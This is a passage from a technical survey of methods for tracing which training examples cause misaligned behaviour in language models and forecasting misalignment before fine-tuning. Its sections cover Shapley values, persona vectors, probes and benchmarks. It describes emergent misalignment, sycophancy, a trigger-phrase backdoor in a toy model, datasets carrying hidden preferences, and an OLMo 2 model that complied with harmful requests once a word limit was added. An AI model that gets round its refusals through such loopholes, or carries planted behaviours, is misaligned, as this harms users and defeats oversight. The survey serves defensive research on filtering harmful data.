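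On three datasets with mislabelled examples, Ghorbani and Zou found the errors fastest by checking the lowest-valued examples first. Checking in order of leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for logistic regression but only about as well as random checking for the other two models. In a test on medical records, removing the patients with the lowest values made cancer predictions more accurate.

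Random variation between training runs can make these values unreliable. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, valued images in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, so two runs produced almost unrelated rankings. They recommend the *Banzhaf value*, which gives every subset the same weight:

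$$\mathrm{Bz}_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value gives a lot of weight to each very small or very large subset because there are few of them, so noise in a few of their scores can change the ranking. Banzhaf values had a rank correlation of 0.856 between runs. They satisfy every Shapley axiom except efficiency, which matters little to someone who only wants a ranking.

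Banzhaf values also take fewer training runs to estimate. The developer trains on random subsets that include each example with probability one half. An example's value is the average score of the subsets that contain it minus the average score of those that don't. Every run helps estimate every value, so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

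When Wang and Jia used the values to find mislabelled data, the Banzhaf value had the best F1 score on 6 of 13 datasets. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, it scored 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the Shapley value and an expected 0.10 for flagging examples at random.

The equal weights can understate the effect of repeated examples. Most subsets contain about half of the examples, and a copy makes a difference only when no other copy is present. If the dataset held ten copies of A, each would have a Shapley value of 0.04 but a Banzhaf value below 0.001. If the data repeats a harmful lesson often, the Banzhaf value could therefore make it look almost harmless.

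### Valuing data during a single run

Sampling methods average over many models that nobody intends to use. In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, values examples for one actual training run. At each step, it treats the batch as the team and considers how the behaviour measure would change if the update used only some of the examples. Because each step is small, a second-order approximation gives the Shapley values directly, without trying any subsets:

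$$\mathrm{Sh}_i^{(t)} \approx -\eta\,\nabla\phi^\top g_i + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^\top H_\phi\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, $B_t$ is the batch, $H_\phi$ is the Hessian of the behaviour measure, and $\eta$ is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The example's value for the run is the sum of these values over all steps.

The first term is the one-step estimate that TracIn adds up. The second accounts for overlap within a batch, so copies in the same batch reduce each other's credit, but copies in different batches don't. Each step also starts from the parameters the real run had reached, which all the earlier examples had already shaped. The result therefore records each example's contribution to one run and doesn't directly predict how a new run without that example would turn out.

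The method obtains the inner products from the same backward pass that trains the model, so the first-order version ran almost as fast as normal training. The second-order version took about twice as long. Wang, Mittal and colleagues applied the method while training GPT-2 Small on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a curated text collection. The second-order version rated about 16% of the text as harmful to the model's performance. After they removed that text and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

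An example's value also depended on when the model saw it. In the first few steps, training on general web pages helped the model predict mathematical text, but later it hurt, and eventually it made little difference.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, adapted it to Adam and kept about 95% of normal training speed. When they estimated Shapley values by retraining, the values under Adam and plain gradient descent had a correlation of only 0.058. They attribute the difference to the optimiser. But Wang and Jia found almost no agreement between runs that differed only in their random seeds, so much of the difference may be noise.

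Comparisons within a single run are better evidence. In these, the Adam version's correlation with the measured effects of single steps was above 0.99, compared with 0.84 for the original formula. Ding and colleagues also removed part of a set of 5,000 film-review sentences and retrained a small language model to classify the rest as positive or negative.

| Share removed | Accuracy without the lowest-valued examples | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy without the highest-valued examples |
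|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |

The order is the same in every row, but the gains over random removal are small. At 20%, the difference is about three of the 872 test sentences.

Other recent work uses shortcuts specific to particular models or training methods. *Local Shapley* (2026) uses the fact that in some models only nearby training points affect a prediction. It found that good selection depends more on identifying the most important examples than on matching their exact values. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) applies Shapley values to preference data for language models. It uses the form of the training objective to reconstruct each combination's score from models trained separately on its members.

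### Dividing credit and choosing data

If A and B came from different sellers, it would be fair to pay each seller half. But a developer who wants to prevent the misalignment needs to know to remove both examples. The Shapley value was designed for dividing payment, and it applies to choosing which examples to remove only under certain conditions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved that without any assumptions about $U$, someone who knows only the Shapley values can do no better than guess which of two datasets has the higher score. A dataset of $n$ examples has $2^n$ subsets, each with its own score, and the calculation reduces these scores to $n$ values. Very different sets of scores can therefore produce identical values, as in the three cases in the table of A and B. The same limit applies to Banzhaf values and leave-one-out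 scores.

This is a worst-case result, and real data is usually more orderly. Wang, Yang and colleagues identify two situations in which choosing the examples with the highest values gives the best possible set:

- The data is a mixture of clean and bad examples, replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, and the developer wants to keep exactly as many examples as there are clean ones.
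- Each example has a fixed weight $w_i$, and the score depends only on the total weight, so that $U(S) = f(w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i)$ for some increasing function $f$. The ranking is then right for a set of any size.

In experiments with logistic regression, selecting examples by Shapley value worked about as well as random selection on clean data, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

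The second condition can hold even when examples overlap a lot. All three cases in the table satisfy it, with equal weights for A and B and a different $f$ in each case. It fails when the examples teach several distinct things. If A and B teach the same skill and a third example teaches another, then once A is included, B adds less than the third example would, and fixed weights cannot represent that. Shapley values may therefore rank harmful examples well when they all push the model towards the same broad misbehaviour, and less well when they teach several unrelated misbehaviours.

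Even then, the developer can't tell from the ranking how many examples to remove, because that depends on $f$, which the Shapley values don't determine. If a small share of the harmful data is enough to cause the full effect, the developer may have to remove nearly all the harmful data before the model improves.

### Scoring examples as a group

Several methods try to account for overlap when they choose data. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, observe that the examples with the highest values are often duplicates or all from one class. Their method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value for each validation question $q$, which takes no extra training runs. It then builds a set $M$ one example at a time to maximise

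$$\sum_q -\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\mathrm{Sh}_i(q)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the benefit levels off. Once the set contains enough examples that help with one question, further help with it counts for little, and the method favours examples that help with other questions. NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every size tested, on models up to Llama 2 7B.

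Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct influence functions in a similar way. If $u_i = H^{-1}g_i$ is the shift in the parameters associated with example $i$, and $u_S$ is the sum of these shifts over a set $S$, their estimate of the effect of removing the set is

$$\frac1n\nabla\phi^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_\phi\,u_S$$

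The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second contains a contribution from every pair of examples. This contribution is positive when the two examples affect the behaviour measure in similar ways. In logistic regression, this makes similar examples with the same label redundant and similar examples with different labels complementary. Heo and colleagues used the estimate to select training data for Llama 3.1 8B and beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Taking the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than random selection.

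Another approach is to remove the top-ranked example, recompute all the scores, and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this often identifies a more influential group, including in small neural networks, but it takes much more computation. This approach would not help with A and B if the scores were leave-one-out effects, because both examples start with a score of zero.

For pretraining, where datasets are far larger, *MATES* (2024) predicts each example's influence separately and acknowledges that it ignores interactions. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) adds a model of how examples affect one another, and the data it selected gave a lower loss than data selected by individual influence. The model was good at predicting when examples would weaken each other's effects, but not when they would strengthen them. This would matter for a safety filter, because examples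 that are harmful in combination can look harmless when tested separately.

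## Forecasts from the model's internal activations

The methods described so far get their scores from losses, gradients or repeated training runs. Another group uses the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes from a text before predicting the next token. These methods often need only a forward pass (one run of the model over the text), so they can score a large dataset with little compute.

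### Directions that stand for traits

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces an activation vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. When a trained model answers questions, its parameters stay fixed but its activations change with the text.

A *direction* is a fixed vector $v$ with as many entries as an activation vector $a$, and the projection $v^\top a$ measures how far $a$ points along it. If responses that show a trait have higher projections than responses that don't, the projection can be used as a linear *probe* to detect the trait. To test whether the direction also affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes (*steering*) and check whether the trait becomes stronger.

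There is good evidence that a single direction in a model's activations can matter for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Soligo and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of an emergently misaligned model at every layer. The share of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. Models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets had developed nearly the same direction, but they all started from the same released model, so other models may differ. Removing the direction only from the changes that fine-tuning had made lowered the share only to 13%. The rest of those changes could evidently still cause most of the misalignment, perhaps by producing the same direction in later layers.

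### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find such directions. It starts with the name of a trait and a short description. The pipeline generates prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, then subtracts the average activations of the two kinds of response:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[a \mid \text{trait present}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a \mid \text{trait absent}\big]$$

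Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). It tested two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a model with each trait's vector produced the matching behaviour. With the evil vector, for example, the model began to talk about unethical acts.

To score a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, the method also has the untrained learner write its own response $y'$ to the same prompt. The score is the *projection difference*:

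$$\mathrm{PD}(z) = v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

The subtraction makes the score depend on the learner. Suppose a flattering response has a projection of 5. If the learner's own response would have a projection of 4.5, the example scores 0.5, because it can add little to the flattery the learner already produces. If the learner's own response would have a projection of 1, the same example scores 4. A content filter would give the example the same rating in both cases.

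Averaging the score over a dataset gives a forecast for the whole set. Anthropic built several datasets that induce unwanted traits. Training on one of them, a set of math problems with wrong answers, made the model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. The forecasts were good at predicting which datasets would produce which traits. Anthropic designed these datasets to have strong effects, so they are an easier test than ordinary data.

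The team therefore also scored single examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They trained models on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring ones and a random selection. The highest-scoring examples produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the lowest-scoring ones usually produced less, even after a language model had removed every example that openly showed the trait. Unexpectedly, requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions scored high for hallucination. The test compared groups, so any single score could still be wrong.

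The same vectors also let developers train on risky data without dropping any of it. *Preventative steering* adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning. Because this already shifts the activations toward the trait, gradient descent changes the parameters less to produce it. When training ends, the developer stops adding the vector. In Anthropic's tests, this method largely prevented the unwanted traits and barely affected MMLU scores. Subtracting the vector after ordinary fine-tuning also suppressed the traits, but it made the model less capable.

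### Concept Influence

Influence functions usually measure an example's effect on the probability of a particular answer. The highest scores can then go to examples that share words with that answer and have little to do with the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use the projection onto a trait direction as the behaviour measure instead. With the minus sign of the usual influence formula, which their version omits, the score is

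$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a_{\text{test}}\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $a_{\text{test}}$ is the activation vector for a test text. The method still needs test texts, which in these experiments were the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly.

Kowal and colleagues argue that projection methods are first-order approximations of this formula. Let $J_{\text{test}}$ and $J_z$ contain the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, for the test text and the training example. By the chain rule, the first gradient is $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$, and the relevant part of the second is $J_z^\top\nabla_a\ell(z)$. The argument then makes four simplifications:

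1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves $-\,v^\top J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top\,\nabla_a\ell(z)$.
2. Replace $J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top$ with the identity matrix too, which leaves $-\,v^\top\nabla_a\ell(z)$.
3. The vector $-\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. Approximate it by $a(x,y) - a(x,y')$, which gives the projection difference.
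4. Drop the learner's own response. This leaves $v^\top a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the *Vector Filter*.

These are large simplifications. Koh and Liang found that removing the Hessian can reverse the sign of a score. The second step assumes that training on an example moves the activations for the test text the same way it moves those for the example itself. This leaves out how far what the model learns about one subject carries over to another, which is the main question in emergent misalignment. The third step replaces a gradient with a difference between two responses, which may point in a rather different direction.

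The filtering tests used four datasets of extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. The team fine-tuned a model on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained. A language model then scored the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

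| Model | Trait | Outcome of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection methods beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but were unreliable on mathematics. |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | Concept Influence and projection difference beat influence functions on every dataset. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
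| Llama 3.1 8B | Evil | The methods that use a trait vector beat influence functions. Insecure code caused no misalignment, so there was nothing to remove. |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | The methods that use a trait vector beat influence functions. The Vector Filter did especially well on opinions and medical advice. |

The weak results on mathematics are expected, given the second simplification. A wrong sum is very different from an evil answer, and the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

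The ranking could also concentrate the harm. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the whole insecure-code mixture, and about ten times as high after training on only the most influential part. Some increase is unsurprising, because selecting the top examples also removes harmless ones. The even mixtures also make the task easier. WildGuard, a content classifier, performed well on such a mixture in tests by Paulo and colleagues, but Kowal and colleagues did not include a content classifier in their comparison.

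The projection methods are much faster than the gradient methods. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the Vector Filter, 142 seconds with projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence. Ordinary influence functions took about as long as Concept Influence. The times for the two gradient methods exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. The projection methods also work on the original model, whereas the gradient methods needed one already trained on the data.

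In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full set raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The Vector Filter is the crudest of the methods but did best in this test, although there was little harm to prevent.

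### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a harmful behaviour that nobody intended, whereas researchers create most misaligned models on purpose. The behaviour appeared in the open model OLMo 2 7B during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference data by making the preferred response to each prompt more likely relative to the rejected one.

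Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused most plain ones, but often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction. Asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused all 100 times. With "no more than 50 words" added to the request, it complied in 95% of attempts.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, built a probe from 150 prompts of this kind. For each prompt, it took the response $y_{\text{after}}$ from the model after DPO and the refusal $y_{\text{before}}$ from the model before it. It ran both through the earlier model, subtracted the activations and averaged the results:

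$$p = \mathbb{E}\big[a(x,y_{\text{after}}) - a(x,y_{\text{before}})\big]$$

The team then scored each training pair by the cosine similarity between $p$ and $a(x,y^+) - a(x,y^-)$, the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected responses. As a check, they steered the earlier model with $p$. The model complied with more harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, so the direction matched this particular behaviour rather than a general tendency to comply.

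In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one declined. Goodfire changed the data in three ways, retrained the model from the start of DPO, and measured harmful responses to 120 real prompts.

| Change to the data | Fall in the rate of harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Drop the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
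| Drop every pair with a response from four particular models | 84% |

Swapping has more effect than dropping because it trains the model to refuse where the original data trained it to comply. This larger effect suggests that many of these pairs had the wrong label. A language model had chosen the preferred responses by grading them against a rubric, and it had sometimes graded a harmful answer above a refusal. The third change was possible because 20 models had written the responses. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four models to remove, and the most effective set came from a version of the probe that compared each pair with each of the 150 prompts separately.

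Dropping the pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping them slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

When the team removed 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than both LESS and a language model that rated the toxicity of each response, but it did worse than both when the team removed only a few thousand. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model. But building the probe required a model that already showed the behaviour.

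### Adding a dataset's average activation

*Manipulating Data Features* (MDF), which Wang and colleagues proposed in *From Data to Behavior*, needs no trained model and no trait vector. It runs the untrained learner over the dataset and averages the activation vector of the last token in each example. It does this separately for every layer $k$, which gives a list of averages $h^{(k)}$. It then asks the learner test questions while adding a multiple of these averages to its activations:

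$$\tilde a^{(k)} = a^{(k)} + \alpha\,h^{(k)}$$

The forecast is how the learner behaves with this change applied. The idea is that a hidden preference leaves a weak trace in the activations, and adding the average makes the trace strong enough to affect the answers.

The main test used the datasets with hidden preferences that a keyword search and GPT-4o had earlier failed to detect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

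| Hidden preference | Before training | MDF forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. Training on a control dataset without the hidden preference also reduced the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from a general effect of fine-tuning that the average activation does not capture.

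The choice of scaling factor $\alpha$ makes even the good forecasts less convincing. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. With 32 examples from the Reagan data, the forecast was 18.8% at a factor of 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3, where the model began to produce nonsense. According to their appendix, they chose the factor that brings out the preference most strongly while the model remains coherent. Since a factor of zero leaves the model unchanged, that rule will almost never forecast a fall in the preference. A developer with a new dataset would need to fix the factor in advance.

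MDF did no better at comparing risks. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of attack prompts. MDF correctly predicted that training on each of four datasets, two of harmless instructions and two of code, would raise this rate. But it predicted larger rises for the instructions than for the code, and the code actually caused the larger rises. Secure code raised the rate most, to 47.85%, compared with 45.40% for insecure code.

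The method took 449 seconds on the panda data, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. So far it has only been useful for whole datasets, and every example in the preference datasets came from a biased source. If only 1% of the examples were biased, the average would contain about a hundredth as much signal.

### Auditing preference data before training

A developer may not know which traits to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search for traits with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or using bold text.

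The team applied this to Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, and grouped features that tend to occur together. For each group, they measured how much more often its features were active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. If the preferred responses contain more of a concept, DPO should make the model express it more. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared its responses before and after training.

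The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the different groups changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which made forecasts for particular kinds of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. The lower figure is understandable, since some of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both results are impressive for a method that doesn't train the model. However, the comparison used prompts from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts changes on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, which are the concern in emergent misalignment.

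The audit predicted that DPO would weaken the model's refusals, and tests on harmful requests confirmed this. The audit also found narrower problems, such as flattering replies to nonsensical physics theories and invented links in answers about sensitive subjects. Goodfire is building this research into a commercial product, and its account of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives an example that people would be unlikely to think of testing for. In one cluster of stories, characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred response describes the scene in detail, while the rejected one is a refusal.

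Bhalla and colleagues found it easier to detect a problem than to fix it. They compared filtering with several other methods, including *reward shaping*, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept from the training reward. When the problem was weakened refusals, reward shaping gave the most consistent improvement across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They point out that filtering can only stop a model from learning a concept, while a larger penalty can also train the model away from it.

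The methods worked less well on the narrow problems. The best one reduced each of the four targeted behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Even after a text search removed the unwanted stories from the data, training still made the model somewhat more likely to write them, perhaps because it learned to do so from other fiction in the data. The section on why removing flagged examples can leave the behaviour in place returns to this problem, with probe results from OLMo 3.

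### Traits that are known and linear

Every method that uses a trait vector assumes that one direction represents the trait, and that moving further along it produces more of the trait. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states this assumption formally, but only for small changes to typical activations, and training can cause large ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, doubling or tripling the added vector did not double or triple the effect, and soon made the text incoherent.

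Some concepts don't fit the assumption well. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual SAE features, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Few features had a consistent effect along one dimension. Features connected with fixed facts usually affected several directions, and those connected with context-dependent operations had more scattered effects. A trait such as flattering people only about physics may be more like the context-dependent features.

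Correlated traits are also hard to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as tables and emojis, often declined too. Many of their probes had evidently picked up formatting in general. Probes based on SAE features were more specific but removed less of the formatting. In a safety filter, a vector meant to detect sycophancy could similarly flag ordinary politeness.

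The direction must also exist before training, because the forecast uses the original model's activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors remain informative across pretraining checkpoints and later stages of training, but describes them as a summary rather than a full account of the mechanism. When the usual extraction procedure finds no usable direction, a vector from a related fine-tuned model can be used instead, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), but a developer screening new data may not have such a model.

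Finally, someone has to choose the trait. Anthropic's pipeline needs a description of it, and Goodfire built its probe only after noticing the formatting loophole. An SAE removes the need to name the trait in advance, but it can only show concepts in its dictionary. Kowal and colleagues trained a toy model with 33 million parameters to write hostile text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for features that this training had created or changed, and used them as the directions for Concept Influence. Without information about the trigger, the method ranked the responsible examples well above the harmless ones, with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 by chance. But the best features came from comparing the model before and after the harmful training, so this version explains damage only after it has happened.

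## Language models that forecast the result of training

Most of the methods so far calculate a forecast from the learner's gradients or activations, so they need access to its parameters. A forecaster can instead learn from records of earlier training runs, or read the data and estimate what the learner will probably learn from it. Both approaches also work for closed models, which outsiders can fine-tune only through the owner's service.

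### Learning from earlier runs

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, built a simulator that predicts the course of a training run. Its input is the list of examples in each batch, and its output is the loss on one test example after every step. If $c_t$ is the batch at step $t$, the prediction is

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t), \qquad \alpha(c_t) = \sum_{i\in c_t}A_i, \quad \beta(c_t) = \sum_{i\in c_t}B_i$$

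Each training example has its own $A_i$ and $B_i$, which the team estimated by regression on past runs. Suppose each batch holds a single example. An example with $A=0.5$ and $B=0$ halves the loss. Starting from a loss of 100, the first such example lowers it by 50 and the second by only 25, so each repetition has less effect. Order can also matter: if one example halves the loss and another subtracts 10, the loss ends at 40 or 45, depending on which comes first. TracIn and influence functions correspond to the special case where $\alpha$ is always 1 and every example has a fixed effect.

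The team fine-tuned T0, a model with 3 billion parameters, 32 times on different selections of 64 examples from a pool of 100. They used 22 runs to build the simulator and 10 to test it. When the team trained only a small set of added parameters, predicted and actual final losses had a rank correlation of about 0.89 on both tasks, compared with at most 0.47 for TracIn. With full fine-tuning, the simulator's correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 across models and tasks. These correlations are calculated across test examples within one run, so they partly reflect that some questions are hard regardless of the training data.

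The simulator needs at least two training steps for every example it covers, so it cannot score new data. It also has no term for pairs of examples, so it cannot distinguish duplicates from examples that teach different things.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, made forecasts for new examples from their text. They studied models that a developer corrects by fine-tuning on questions the model got wrong. A correction can cause wrong answers on unrelated subjects. In one case, fixing an answer about public relations made FLAN-T5 wrongly label two questions about losing weight as not duplicates.

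Their forecaster uses a small language model to turn each example into a vector $h$. The predicted probability that learning example $i$ will make the model forget example $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(b_j - h_i^\top h_j\big)$$

where $b_j$ reflects how often earlier corrections made the model forget $j$. Jin and Ren suggest that the vectors act as compressed gradients, which would make this a learned version of one-step lookahead. With full fine-tuning of a FLAN-T5 model, the forecasts had an F1 score of 51.5, against 48.4 for simply predicting that often-forgotten examples would be forgotten again.

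Even forecasts of this quality were useful. When the team corrected a series of errors in a larger FLAN-T5, its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 4.4%. Mixing in random earlier examples reduced the fall to 1.9%, and mixing in those most likely to be forgotten reduced it to 0.14%. If a new example is forecast to cause forgetting, a developer can therefore mix in earlier examples instead of dropping the new one.

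### A benchmark for forecasting misalignment

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues test whether language models can predict, before any training, what misaligned behavior a dataset will teach. Each question in their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, specifies a learner, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the learner on the dataset will make that failure meaningfully more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 learners, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

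Ten of the datasets each show one kind of failure in one field. One contains business advice that praises bad ideas, and another contains deliberately shallow coding help. The team removed examples that a GPT-5 monitor flagged as unsafe. Six more datasets contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and the share of examples showing a failure ranges from none to half.

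To find the true outcome, the team fine-tuned the learner and gave it 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, 20 times each, before and after training. Exactly one of the four answers to each question is misaligned. Let $\Delta$ be the average rise in how often the learner chooses it. The failure counts as having emerged if two conditions hold:

- A statistical test that compares each question before and after training finds a significant rise ($p<0.05$).
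- The rise is larger than harmless training would explain, so that $\Delta > \mu + K\sigma$. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same learner trains on the six harmless datasets, and the team chose $K$ for each learner to keep false alarms rare.

The second condition is necessary because, with 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can be significant.

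The test set combines the five most capable learners, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with nine datasets. The forecasters' training data contains none of these models or datasets. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants to predict how a stronger one will respond to new data. But all five learners are well behind today's best models. The test set has 426 questions, and the failure emerged in 22% of them.

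### Four signals and a logistic regression

The best forecaster combines four signals:

- The *base rate* $\alpha$ is how often this failure mode emerged in the training cases.
- *Coherence* $\gamma$ is a score for how consistently the dataset pushes the learner towards this failure.
- *Spillover* $B$ is the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any failure mode.
- *Susceptibility* $b$ is how often the learner chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

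To obtain the coherence scores, GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report and some of the raw examples to score each failure mode. A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b$$

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its mean. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If coherence and spillover are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%.

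Coherence and spillover are almost the same number in most cases, with a correlation of 0.97, so the regression cannot separate their effects. The negative weight on coherence therefore does not mean that coherent data is safer, and leaving coherence out of the regression changes almost nothing. The large weight on spillover is consistent with emergent misalignment, in which a dataset that causes one failure usually causes several.

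Chen and colleagues compare forecasters mainly by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The learner itself | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
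| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on the training cases | 0.682 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker learners | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |

The frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made forecasts that were close to guesses. They did much better after seeing the results of training weaker learners on the same dataset, and most of that gain came from the first result.

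GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the regression when given the same signals, but its probabilities were less accurate. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Forecasting 22% for every case would score about 0.173, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The regression would therefore be much safer to use with a fixed threshold.

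The headline AUROC can overstate how useful a forecaster is. The base rate, which ignores the dataset, scores 0.713, better than any directly prompted frontier model. When the failure mode is fixed and only the dataset and learner vary, the base rate's AUROC is exactly 0.5, while the full regression still scores 0.79. Reading the data therefore does help a developer choose what to train on.

However, only one of the regression's signals, susceptibility, depends on the learner, and it has a small weight. The forecaster therefore resembles a content filter, giving nearly the same forecast for every model. Yet the training outcomes varied a great deal between models. Up to 40% of the variation came from the particular pairing of model and dataset, although that figure includes noise in the labels. The regression needs no access to the learner's internals, unlike the method of Wang and colleagues,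 which adds a dataset's average activation to the learner's.

Language models do better when they only have to identify a side effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) searched for ordinary-looking datasets that produce unexpected behaviour. In tests on 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a resulting behaviour 63% of the time and a frontier model 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models were not reliably better. This task is probably easier than the benchmark's, which also requires judging whether the data will have any effect.

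### Using the forecasts to filter examples

Chen and colleagues choose which examples to remove by giving a classifier the dataset's forecast as background information. In each round, the forecaster estimates the risk of every failure mode and identifies the patterns in the data responsible for it. The classifier then removes examples that show one of the high-risk failures, and the process repeats until no risk is above its normal level for harmless data.

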